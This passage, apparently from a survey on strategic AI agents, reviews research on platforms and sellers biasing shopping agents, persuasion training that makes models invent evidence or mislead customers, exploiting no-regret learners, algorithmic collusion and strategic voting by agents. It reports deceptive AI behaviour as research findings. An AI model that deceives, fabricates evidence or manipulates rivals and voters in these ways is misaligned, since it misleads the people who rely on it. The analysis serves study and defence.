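The agent is more likely to choose products with higher scores. Before any bias is added, the best product (quality 0.90, price 0.49) scores −0.012 and the worst (quality 0.20, price 0.32) scores −0.066, a difference of 0.054. First place in the list adds 1.30 to a product's score, and second or third place adds 0.90. The order of the list therefore affects the choice far more than the differences between the products do.

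The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' bids for a prominent place. It takes a share of the winning seller's bid, so it profits when high bidders win. The sellers choose their bids and how aggressively to word their descriptions. Persuasive wording can raise a score by up to 1.50, but has much less effect in positions the agent tends to overlook. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning and never communicate.

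Affonso compared four versions of this market. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0.303 | – |
| **Platform only** | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| **Sellers only** | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| **Platform and sellers** | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers lose 37.1% when both sides adapt, compared with the 17.4% they would lose if the two separate effects added up. When the platform ranks by quality, persuasion steers the agent towards better products, because they sit where persuasive wording works best and their sellers have larger profits to spend on it. When the ranking depends on bids, a seller of a poor product can buy a top position and use the same wording there. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

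The size of the extra harm is doubtful because the platform-only market is a poor benchmark. Every seller there bids zero, so by the paper's formula the platform earns nothing under any ranking, and the 27.0% loss cannot come from the platform learning which rankings earn more. Another of Affonso's tests avoids this problem by fixing the ranking rule and letting only the sellers adapt. The sellers helped consumers when quality had at least a third of the weight in the ranking, but caused a 69.2% loss when the ranking depended only on bids.

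Affonso's market is simulated, and the shopping agent is a formula rather than a language model. Only the sizes of its biases are based on measurements, and some of those, such as the effect of product badges, come partly from research on human shoppers. The most important bias, towards products high on the list, is based on a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half 77% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found almost no preference for list position in GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the buyers in Tang and colleagues' experiment relied on position mainly after the descriptions had stopped being useful. The bias probably depends on the model and on what else the agent can see, but Affonso's formula keeps it constant. When he removed the biases, the extra harm fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

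The name "tacit collusion" is also a little misleading, because prices in this model never change, and a platform and its sellers are not rivals. Neither side needs to trust or punish the other, because each profits from the bias whatever the other does.

### Does training for success make models deceptive?

The sellers in the *Toolflation* experiment exaggerated without any special training, but a company might also train its model on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of training on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two drafts, and the model then trained on the winning draft.

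The table shows results for the more successful of two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The other columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting a product or for disinformation.

| Setting and model | Gain | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
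|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports relative changes, which look larger. For example, the 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Two of the abstract's three main comparisons also combine results from different training runs. One pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

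The results do not show that deception caused the models to win. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but barely improved, and Llama's social media posts did better even though they contained less disinformation. Fine-tuning alone can change a model's accuracy, so training on randomly picked drafts would be a useful control.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Like the simulated customers, people preferred the trained model's version, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. The training included no feedback from after a purchase, when real customers might be dissatisfied to find that a smartwatch case advertised as silicone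 was made of something else.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with a different method. Their models prosecuted historical trials from London's Old Bailey using a fixed list of evidence, while another model played a juror. The reward was mainly the change in the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Against a sceptical juror, training Qwen3-8B raised this change from 0.37 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour them over invention.

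Some of these invented claims were mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the evidence supported the models' invented claims. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, yet the models became worse at recognising them. Teaching a model to detect inventions did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, some training on honest examples and a penalty for misconduct.

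*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of similar reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues trained for 100 steps and rewarded persuasion directly, and either choice might explain why their results differed. Rewarding a model for persuading others can make it much less truthful, but how much depends on the reward, the audience and the length of training.

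### Finding the liar among four informants

Whether an agent gains from deception also depends on how well its targets detect it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts, which are simple scripts, send it reports, and one scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so the lies eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

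Anthropic compared the agents with two fixed strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the scouts' reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout as soon as contradictions with two others identify it as the liar. If one scout falsely reports that the north road is clear and two others report that it is blocked, "trust everyone" weights the three scouts equally, then and in every later decision, while "learn who lies" stops using the scout that lied.

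Newer Claude models came closer to the second strategy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios Anthropic tried. Anthropic tested only its own models, so the results do not show how agents from other companies would do.

A scripted liar is also easier to catch than a strategic one, because it works alone and does not save its lies for the most valuable decisions. Two scouts who gave the same false report could get an honest scout excluded under the "learn who lies" rule. Buyers in a market may not have overlapping reports to compare. In Tang and colleagues' market, the only description of each program came from its seller, so a buyer could have caught a false claim only by trying the program and remembering the result.

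## Can an agent profit from the way a rival learns?

A competitor can mislead a learning agent without lying to it. Learning programs favour actions that have brought high rewards before, so a competitor that partly controls the rewards can steer what they do next. Whether this works depends on the learning rule, and researchers have proved which rules are vulnerable.

### Regret and multiplicative weights

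Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what its best single action would have earned if it had played that action in every round:

regret = max over a of Σ u(a, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t)

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, assuming its rival made the same moves. If a seller earned $400 over 100 rounds and would have earned $460 by always charging the low price, its best fixed choice, its regret is $60. This calculation ignores how the rival might have responded to different prices, and a clever rival can exploit that omission.

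A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. The multiplicative-weights rule is a standard way to achieve this. The program gives each action a weight, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights, and updates every weight after each round:

new weight = old weight × (1 + η × payoff)

The step size η is 0.5 in this example, though real programs use much smaller values.

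| Round | Payoff of A, B | Weight of A, B | Chance of A next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | – | 1, 1 | 50% |
| **1** | 1, 0 | 1.5, 1 | 60% |
| **2** | 1, 0 | 2.25, 1 | 69% |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 2.25, 1.5 | 60% |
| **4** | 0, 1 | 2.25, 2.25 | 50% |

Two good rounds for B only cancel two good rounds for A. After ten good rounds for A, the program would choose A 98% of the time, and B would need ten good rounds before the program chose it as often as A. Computer scientists call a learner mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose past total payoff is well below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights and several other common no-regret rules are mean-based, and all of them adapt slowly when conditions change.

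### Teaching a learner and then changing course

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed how a seller can profit from this slowness. In its example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at $0.25 in half of the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller $0.25 a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1. The buyer's program keeps a separate record for each value. When the value is $1, buying never loses money. When it is $0.50, buying gained $0.50 a round while the item was free and now loses $0.50 a round, so the total stays positive until the end and the program keeps buying. When it is $0.25, the past gains cover the losses from 200 rounds of buying at $1. The seller therefore makes a sale in every round from 601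 to 800 and in half of the remaining 400, when the value is $0.50 or $1, which brings in $400.

With a more elaborate menu of bids, the seller can collect almost all of the buyer's value, about $600 here, from any mean-based learner, even without knowing how often each value occurs. A buyer that never bids above its value loses less, but the seller can still earn $350 by setting a minimum price and lowering it over time.

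Braverman and colleagues also built a no-regret learner that resists this manipulation. It checks whether it would have done better by behaving as it does when its value is lower. When its value is $0.50, for example, it finds that it would have done better by stopping at round 800, as it does when its value is $0.25. Against this learner, the seller can earn no more than it would by charging the best fixed price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds.

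After 600 free rounds, a program has some reason to keep paying $1 for something worth $0.50, because it cannot easily tell whether the high price is permanent or temporary. If it discarded its past experience after every surprise, it would be easy to fool in other ways. Braverman and colleagues also cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing are consistent with no-regret learning, so it is plausible to assume that agents learn this way.

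In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked the same question about two-player games in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the other player best respond. A player can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by repeating the strategy until the learner finds the best response. This requires that each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than any given alternative. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

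The opponent can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner. In the game below, adapted from theirs, the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives the opponent a payoff of 2. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the Stackelberg value is only 0.

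Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 100 rounds and Bottom for the next 100. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, while Middle's total falls to −100. After the switch, Left loses its small lead to Right within about ten rounds. Middle now earns 1 a round, but it needs all 100 rounds to get back to zero. The learner therefore plays Right for about 90 rounds, and the opponent earns about 180.

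The learner earns about 0 in total and has no regret, because no single column would have earned more than 0. But it has large swap regret, which compares what a learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing each action, every time it was used, with its best substitute. Replacing Right with Middle in those 90 rounds would have earned the learner 90 more.

Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin if the learner has no swap regret. The same holds for a no-regret learner if it has only two actions, since no regret then implies no swap regret, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Programmers can add this defence to any no-regret learner by converting its rule into one without swap regret.

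Finding the best plan against a learner is much harder than finding a profitable one. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) both study this difficulty. The difficulty offers learners little protection, because the profitable plans described above have only two phases each.

### Giving one's own agent a false goal

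An owner who cannot control an agent's individual moves can still influence rivals by choosing what to tell the agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) models this as a game between owners. Each owner reports a cost or a valuation to a no-regret agent, the agents play many rounds, and the owners receive the resulting payoffs.

One of their examples is a Cournot market, scaled up here to whole numbers. The price is $120 minus $1 for each unit the two firms produce, and each unit costs $60 to make.

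| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both report $60** | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| **One reports $45** | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
| **Both report $48** | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

The firm that reports $45 makes its own agent produce too much, but the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. The rival's owner can do the same, and in equilibrium both owners report $48. Both firms then earn less than they would by reporting truthfully, and their customers pay less.

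In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both owners end up better off with false reports than with honest ones. In games like matching pennies, where the players want opposite outcomes, each owner can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but at equilibrium both earn exactly what they would have earned with honest reports.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person who bids directly can never gain by misstating a value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid and has a reason to bid less than the item is worth. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that these incentives reverse when people bid through learning agents. Owners can gain by misstating their values to their own agents in a second-price auction, but do best by reporting them truthfully in a first-price auction.

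In simulated repeated second-price auctions between two multiplicative-weights agents with values of 1 and 0.5, the agent with the higher value soon won every time, but it paid an average of about 0.27 instead of 0.5. Once the other agent always loses, all its bids earn nothing, so it never learns to bid its full value. An owner whose true value is 0.4 should lose to a rival at 0.5, but by reporting a value of 1 to its agent, it wins every auction at about 0.27 and gains roughly 0.13 each time.

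In the first-price auction, the agent with the higher value learns to bid just above the other's value, so it wins and pays about what a second-price auction is designed to charge. Its owner then has no reason to lie to it. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two mean-based agents whose bids settle into a stable pattern.

The auction format alone does not determine whether an agent can profit from the way a rival learns. Earlier research found that agents learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if they first bid at random for a long period. In a first-price auction for two advertising slots, owners who misreported strategically kept 89% of the total value. The auctioneer got 11%, compared with 31% when owners reported honestly.

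### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning sellers that kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a seller can also keep prices high without ever reacting to its rival.

In a simple model of Bertrand competition, two sellers with no costs offer identical products to a fixed number of customers who will pay up to $1, so the competitive price is close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret learner. The other draws its price at random between $0 and $1 each day, regardless of what the learner does.

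If the learner charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. These earnings are highest at a price of $0.50, so the learner settles there and earns $0.25 per customer in the market. The random seller draws a lower price and wins on half of the days, earning an average of $0.125 per customer in the market. Customers pay an average of $0.375.

The random seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability c/p. The learner then earns p × c/p = c at every price from c up to just under $1, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes the learner prefer the top of that range. The random seller earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about $0.37, and customers pay about $0.74.

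Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same price in numerical tests with up to 200 price levels. Their general theorem guarantees a much lower price but covers far more cases. Prices stay at or above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price against any no-regret learner, as long as the other seller earns at least what it would by pricing uniformly at random. The learner profits too, so its owner has little reason to replace it. If the learner also has no swap regret, the two programs can form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even when each owner can choose any algorithm.

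This case is a problem for economists who define collusion by a scheme of rewards and punishments and attribute other high prices to sellers' mistakes. Here nobody punishes anyone, and both sellers are doing as well as they can. If investigators forced the learner to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs, the random seller would not respond. A ban on algorithms that react to competitors would not catch the random seller either. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) notes that the traditional approach of looking for explicit collusion also fails, because these sellers have no secret deal.

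Regulators could test for swap regret instead. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that this test would catch the random seller, and that two sellers cannot both pass it while prices stay above the competitive level. In the simple example, the random seller earns $0.125 but could have earned almost $0.50 against the same rival prices by always charging just under $0.50. It gives up that profit because steady undercutting would teach the learner to charge less.

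The audit therefore detects the manipulation by its cost. But it would also penalise a firm that had made no agreement and never responded to its rival, which goes well beyond what US courts have treated as collusion. A firm could also fail the audit simply because its pricing software was bad.

### Regret and exploitability in LLM agents

An LLM agent has no fixed learning rule, so researchers have to measure its regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models. In each round, a model received the past losses of every action and gave probabilities for its next choice. It was not instructed to minimise regret. In most tests, including repeated games with up to four agents, average regret fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms.

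GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did badly against an adversary that assigned the larger loss to whichever action the model had just favoured. Researchers could not rule out that the models' regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They also could not rule this out when the better action alternated and the losses were noisy.

Even low regret would not make these models safe from exploitation. Their explanations show that they tended to add up or average past results, much as a mean-based learner does, and a rival exploits this habit by teaching and then switching. But GPT-4 recognised a strictly alternating pattern, which a mean-based learner cannot do, so it might also notice a sudden switch sooner. Playing Deng and colleagues' game against LLM agents would directly test whether they can be exploited this way.

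Some models reason about a task better than they act on it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Google's Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about a simple choice task 87% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it still chose the best option it had already tried instead of exploring others. Reinforcement learning lowered regret in two smaller Gemma models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested three open-weight models and similarly attributed their difficulties to broken links between what they observe, believe and do.

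Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent could gain from a player's strategy. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) measured it in newly generated games, which a model cannot have memorised. In games with five to seven actions per player, exploitability was below the paper's threshold of 0.10 in only 2% of games before extra training, and in 61% after training on solved games with two or three actions. This suggests models can learn a general method for finding safe strategies, although one-off games do not test whether an opponent can mislead them over time.

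*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) addresses that problem by training a model to reduce swap regret directly. If the method worked for a full LLM agent, Deng and colleagues' theorem would imply a limit on what an opponent could gain by teaching and switching. So far, the analysis covers only a single-layer model, which is far simpler than any commercial LLM.

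*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that agents which infer their opponents' strategies and plan ahead will eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even without special training. Its experiments used copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing each other in five games. An opponent that deliberately teaches false lessons is a harder test. Most of the models in these studies are also small or well behind the strongest agents of late 2026.

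## Do AI agents vote strategically?

Agents that must reach a joint decision often vote on it. An agent votes strategically when it casts a ballot that differs from its true ranking of the options in order to get a better outcome. Theorists proved in the 1970s that under almost every voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by voting strategically, but researchers have only begun to measure whether LLM agents find and use these opportunities.

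### Where agents vote

Some systems use votes to choose among candidate answers. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has a model answer the same question several times, ranking the possible answers each time, and combines the rankings. In *MALLM* (2025), a framework for groups of LLM agents, each agent reads everyone's solutions and either approves as many as it likes or divides ten points among them. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) applies seven voting rules to medical diagnoses by five agents. These agents usually share a principal that wants the right answer, so they have little reason to vote insincerely. They would have more reason to if they belonged to different owners and only the winning answer earned money.

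In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents wrote tasks, answered them and scored each other's answers. The simulated workers in *LLM Economist* (2025) instead elect a planner every year to set their taxes. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that elected a leader to manage a common resource had 55.4% higher welfare on average than leaderless groups and survived more than twice as long. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of voting from the effect of having a leader.

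Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online groups whose members vote on rules and on spending real money through software on a blockchain. In *DAO-AI* (2025), an agent's simulated votes matched the final outcome about 93% of the time, though that figure means little without the share of proposals that pass anyway. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a design in which agents score each proposal and the organisation accepts the result without human review. EconoTimes reported in *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) that the Ethereum blockchain's standards repository added a draft standard for group decisions by AI agents in October 2026. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals at two DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, in which as few as three to five voters could decide most votes.

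### One election under five rules

Suppose five agents choose between A, B and C.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two agents** | A | B | C |
| **Two agents** | B | A | C |
| **One agent** | C | B | A |

Under plurality, each agent votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. If every agent votes for its favourite, A and B get two votes each, C gets one, and A wins the tie. This is the worst result for the last agent, which voted for C. C could not have won, so the agent loses nothing by switching to B, which then wins by three votes to two.

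Other rules give different agents a reason to misreport.

| Rule | How it works | Sincere result | Who can gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plurality** | One point for each first choice | A 2, B 2, C 1: A wins | The agent that prefers C |
| **Borda** | Two points for a first choice, one for a second | B 7, A 6, C 2: B wins | Either agent that prefers A |
| **Approval** | One point from each agent that approves; here, sincere agents approve their top two | B 5, A 4, C 1: B wins | Either agent that prefers A |
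| **Instant runoff** | Eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes, until one is left | C goes out, then B beats A 3–2 | Nobody |
| **Copeland** | One point for each head-to-head majority win, half for a tie | B 2, A 1, C 0: B wins | Nobody |

Under Borda's rule, an agent that prefers A can move B to last place, below C. A and B then have 6 points each, and A wins the tie. Under approval voting, the same agent can approve only A, which produces a 4–4 tie that A also wins. The French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's rule and gave it up because voters could manipulate it in this kind of way. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) recounts Borda's reply: "My scheme is intended for only honest men".

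### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Nobody can gain under instant runoff or Copeland in this example, but other sets of rankings give somebody an opportunity under those rules too. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that this problem is nearly universal. Their theorem applies to a rule if:

- there are at least three options;
- voters may submit any strict ranking of them;
- the rule always picks exactly one winner, and the ballots alone determine it;
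- every option wins for at least one set of ballots.

Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a dictatorship. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get an outcome it prefers by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. In a dictatorship, the same voter's first choice always wins.

The theorem does not cover votes between two options. An ordinary majority vote is strategy-proof in that case, so an agent that votes for or against a single DAO proposal cannot gain from that vote by misreporting its preference. The theorem also does not cover rules that use chance, or rules that apply only when voters' rankings follow a common pattern.

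Grossi gives a proof that starts with one voter changing its ballot. If the rule is strategy-proof and the change moves the win from X to Y, the voter's old ballot must have ranked X above Y, and its new one must rank Y above X. Otherwise, a voter whose true ranking matched one of the two ballots would gain by submitting the other.

A group of voters is "blocking" if it can stop any option Y from winning when all its members rank some other option X above Y. All the voters together are a blocking group. In any split of the voters into two groups, exactly one group is blocking. The hardest step is showing that the overlap of two blocking groups, G and H, is also blocking. Suppose it isn't. Then the voters outside the overlap must form a blocking group. Let the voters rank three options as follows, with any others below them.

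| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| **In both G and H** | X, Y, Z |
| **In H only** | Y, Z, X |
| **In G only** | Z, X, Y |
| **In neither** | Z, Y, X |

Y cannot win because everyone in G ranks X above Y, and Z cannot win because everyone in H ranks Y above Z. If the overlap of G and H were not blocking, X could not win either, because everyone outside the overlap ranks Z above X. But the rule must pick a winner, so the overlap must be blocking. This step requires at least three options, because two cannot form such a cycle.

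Therefore, if a blocking group splits in two, one of the parts is also blocking. If we start with all the voters and keep splitting the blocking part, we eventually reach a blocking group with a single voter. No option that this voter ranks below its first choice can win, so the voter is a dictator.

The theorem guarantees that some set of ballots gives a voter an opportunity to manipulate the result, but not that such opportunities are common. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that under any reasonable rule for three options, a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with a probability too large to ignore.

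### Is a profitable misreport too hard to find?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed getting around the theorem by choosing a rule under which voters cannot work out how to manipulate. They asked how hard it is, given everyone else's ballots, to find a ballot that makes a favoured option X win. This is easy for plurality and Borda. The voter puts X first, then fills each place below it with any option that can go there without making X lose. If at some point no option fits, no ballot will make X win.

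Instant runoff is harder to manipulate, because moving one option on a ballot can change which option is eliminated first and therefore every later round. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) proved that manipulation is NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which is the same rule when there is one winner. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the election. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argues for relying on such results when the voters are software, on the grounds that software agents have neither human intuition nor the computing power to solve NP-hard problems.

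This defence offers little protection in elections with few options. Three options allow only 6 rankings, five allow 120 and ten allow about 3.6 million, so a program that knows the other ballots can try them all. With 20 options there are more than two quintillion rankings, and trying them all is impractical.

Computational hardness is a weak guarantee against manipulation, even in larger elections, because it concerns the worst case. *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* notes that a problem can have infinitely many hard cases even if most cases are easy. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites experiments by Walsh in which the single transferable vote was easy to manipulate, although manipulating it is hard in theory. However, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) cautions that many proofs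 that manipulation is easy apply only narrowly, and that correlations between real votes may make manipulation very different in practice.

Capable models weaken the defence further, though they don't make every NP-hard case easy. An LLM agent that can write and run code can use any search method a programmer could, so the argument that agents lack the intuition to vote strategically no longer holds. In an election with few options, the main obstacle is then not knowing the other ballots. Nokia's *designing fair elections for intelligent agents* warns that voters who know what others intend have more power in practice than voters who don't, even when all their ballots count equally. The same problem would arise among agents with unequal models or unequal access to data.

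### A benchmark still waiting for its models

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test of whether LLM agents can find a profitable misreport. It reports no results for any LLM, but it gives the scores of three simple strategies as baselines for comparing models later.

Each election has five voters, one of them an LLM, and three, four or five options. The prompt gives the model its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. Before the model answers, a program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, and records which ones elect an option that the model's true ranking places above the winner if it voted sincerely. The score therefore depends only on the ballot, not on the model's explanation.

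The 600 elections cover the five rules in the table above. A profitable misreport exists in exactly half of them, so the test measures both whether models can find one and whether they vote sincerely when there is none. The plan is to run four unnamed models on every election with four different prompts, for a total of 9,600 answers. One prompt asks for a sincere ballot, one asks for the best achievable winner, one adds that honest voting is important, and one tells the model that it is an expert in voting theory.

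The exact search finds a manipulation in every election where one exists, a voter that picks a ballot at random finds one in 22.0% of them, and a voter that always submits its true ranking never finds one. On average, random ballots improve the winner by only 0.05 places in the voter's true ranking, against 1.26 for the exact search, because many random ballots lead to a winner the voter likes less.

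| Rule | Random ballot succeeds | Average gain from the best ballot |
|---|---|---|
| **Instant runoff** | 29.9% | 1.32 places |
| **Plurality** | 26.9% | 1.32 places |
| **Copeland** | 21.7% | 1.25 places |
| **Approval** | 18.7% | 1.10 places |
| **Borda** | 12.8% | 1.32 places |

When a profitable misreport exists, instant runoff is thus the easiest of the five voting rules to manipulate by luck. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues nevertheless predict that LLMs will find manipulations more often under plurality, where the count is simpler.

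The random voter also misreports in 92.8% of the elections where it has nothing to gain. Chance alone explains this rate, since five of the six possible rankings of three options differ from the true one, and the share is higher with more options. The measure is also flawed because it counts any departure from the true ranking as a misreport. Under plurality, only the first choice affects the result, so an agent that swaps its second and third choices counts as manipulating even though the swap has no effect.

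Every prompt asks for a sincere ballot, asks for the best winner or praises honesty, so the results don't show how a model votes without such guidance. Each answer is also limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model is told to output only a ballot. An agent that could write a short search program would probably score far higher.

The effect of the prompts may also depend on the model. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in strategic games. According to a summary by MATS, a research fellowship, model families sometimes responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

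### Voters that must guess

The benchmark shows the model all the other ballots. Few real voters know that much, and under some voting rules this lack of information is a strong protection against manipulation. Grossi notes that when a Borda voter knows nothing about the other ballots, any misreport that could help them could also hurt them.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024), trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options. They varied how much each network knew about the other ballots. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively hard, the reverse of the order for random ballots. This is probably because moving a strong rival to the bottom of a Borda ballot often helps even if the voter knows only roughly who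 is ahead, whereas under instant runoff the voter needs to predict the order of elimination.

Public leaderboards rank AI models by asking users to compare two anonymous answers, so a user who wants to promote one model would normally have to work out which answer came from it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how a user can avoid this step by choosing prompts that favour the model. For example, if only one model handles Amharic well, the user can write every prompt in Amharic and vote honestly for the better answer each time.

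The other four voters in the benchmark are always sincere, so the agent never has to account for other strategic voters. Suppose three agents vote by plurality, with ties again broken alphabetically, and their true rankings are A, C, B for the first, B, C, A for the second and C, B, A for the third. Sincere votes produce a three-way tie that A wins, which is the worst result for the second and third agents. The second can prevent this by voting for C if the third votes sincerely, and the third can prevent it by voting for B if the second votes sincerely. If both switch, the result is another three-way tie and A still wins.

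Agents that adjust their votes one at a time avoid this trap. Grossi reports that strategic voting then lowers the winner's quality only slightly under plurality but can lower it much more under Borda. Looking ahead to how others will vote is much harder than reacting to how they have voted. *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* (2026) studies voters who act in turn, may abstain and foresee everyone's later choices. It proves that working out the result is PSPACE-complete when ballots are restricted, which makes the problem at least as hard as any NP-complete one.

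People often miss opportunities to gain by acting strategically. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analysed 115 elections in which groups of four people chose a leader to take a quiz for a shared payout. In about 70% of them, at least one person could have done better by changing their ballot or how willing they said they were to lead. An LLM agent could therefore miss many such opportunities and still vote about as strategically as a person.

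Some LLM agents understand that votes can be wasted. In a leader election from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent running on a Qwen model told a rival that the rival's candidacy was weakening their side and asked it to "stop splintering the vote". This example comes from a single log, so it can't establish how often agents reason this way. Persuading others to vote together also raises separate questions about coalitions.

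A sincere agent can also cast a strategic vote if the person it represents misreports their preferences. *Habermolt* (2026) is a public platform where agents deliberate on behalf of people, based on the views those people give them. In the five-agent example, the last agent's principal could say that B is their favourite, and an honest agent would then cast the strategic ballot for them. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how people choose what to reveal to such representatives. Kolumbus and Nisan found a similar incentive for owners to misstate their costs to their own pricing agents.

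### Errors that look like strategy

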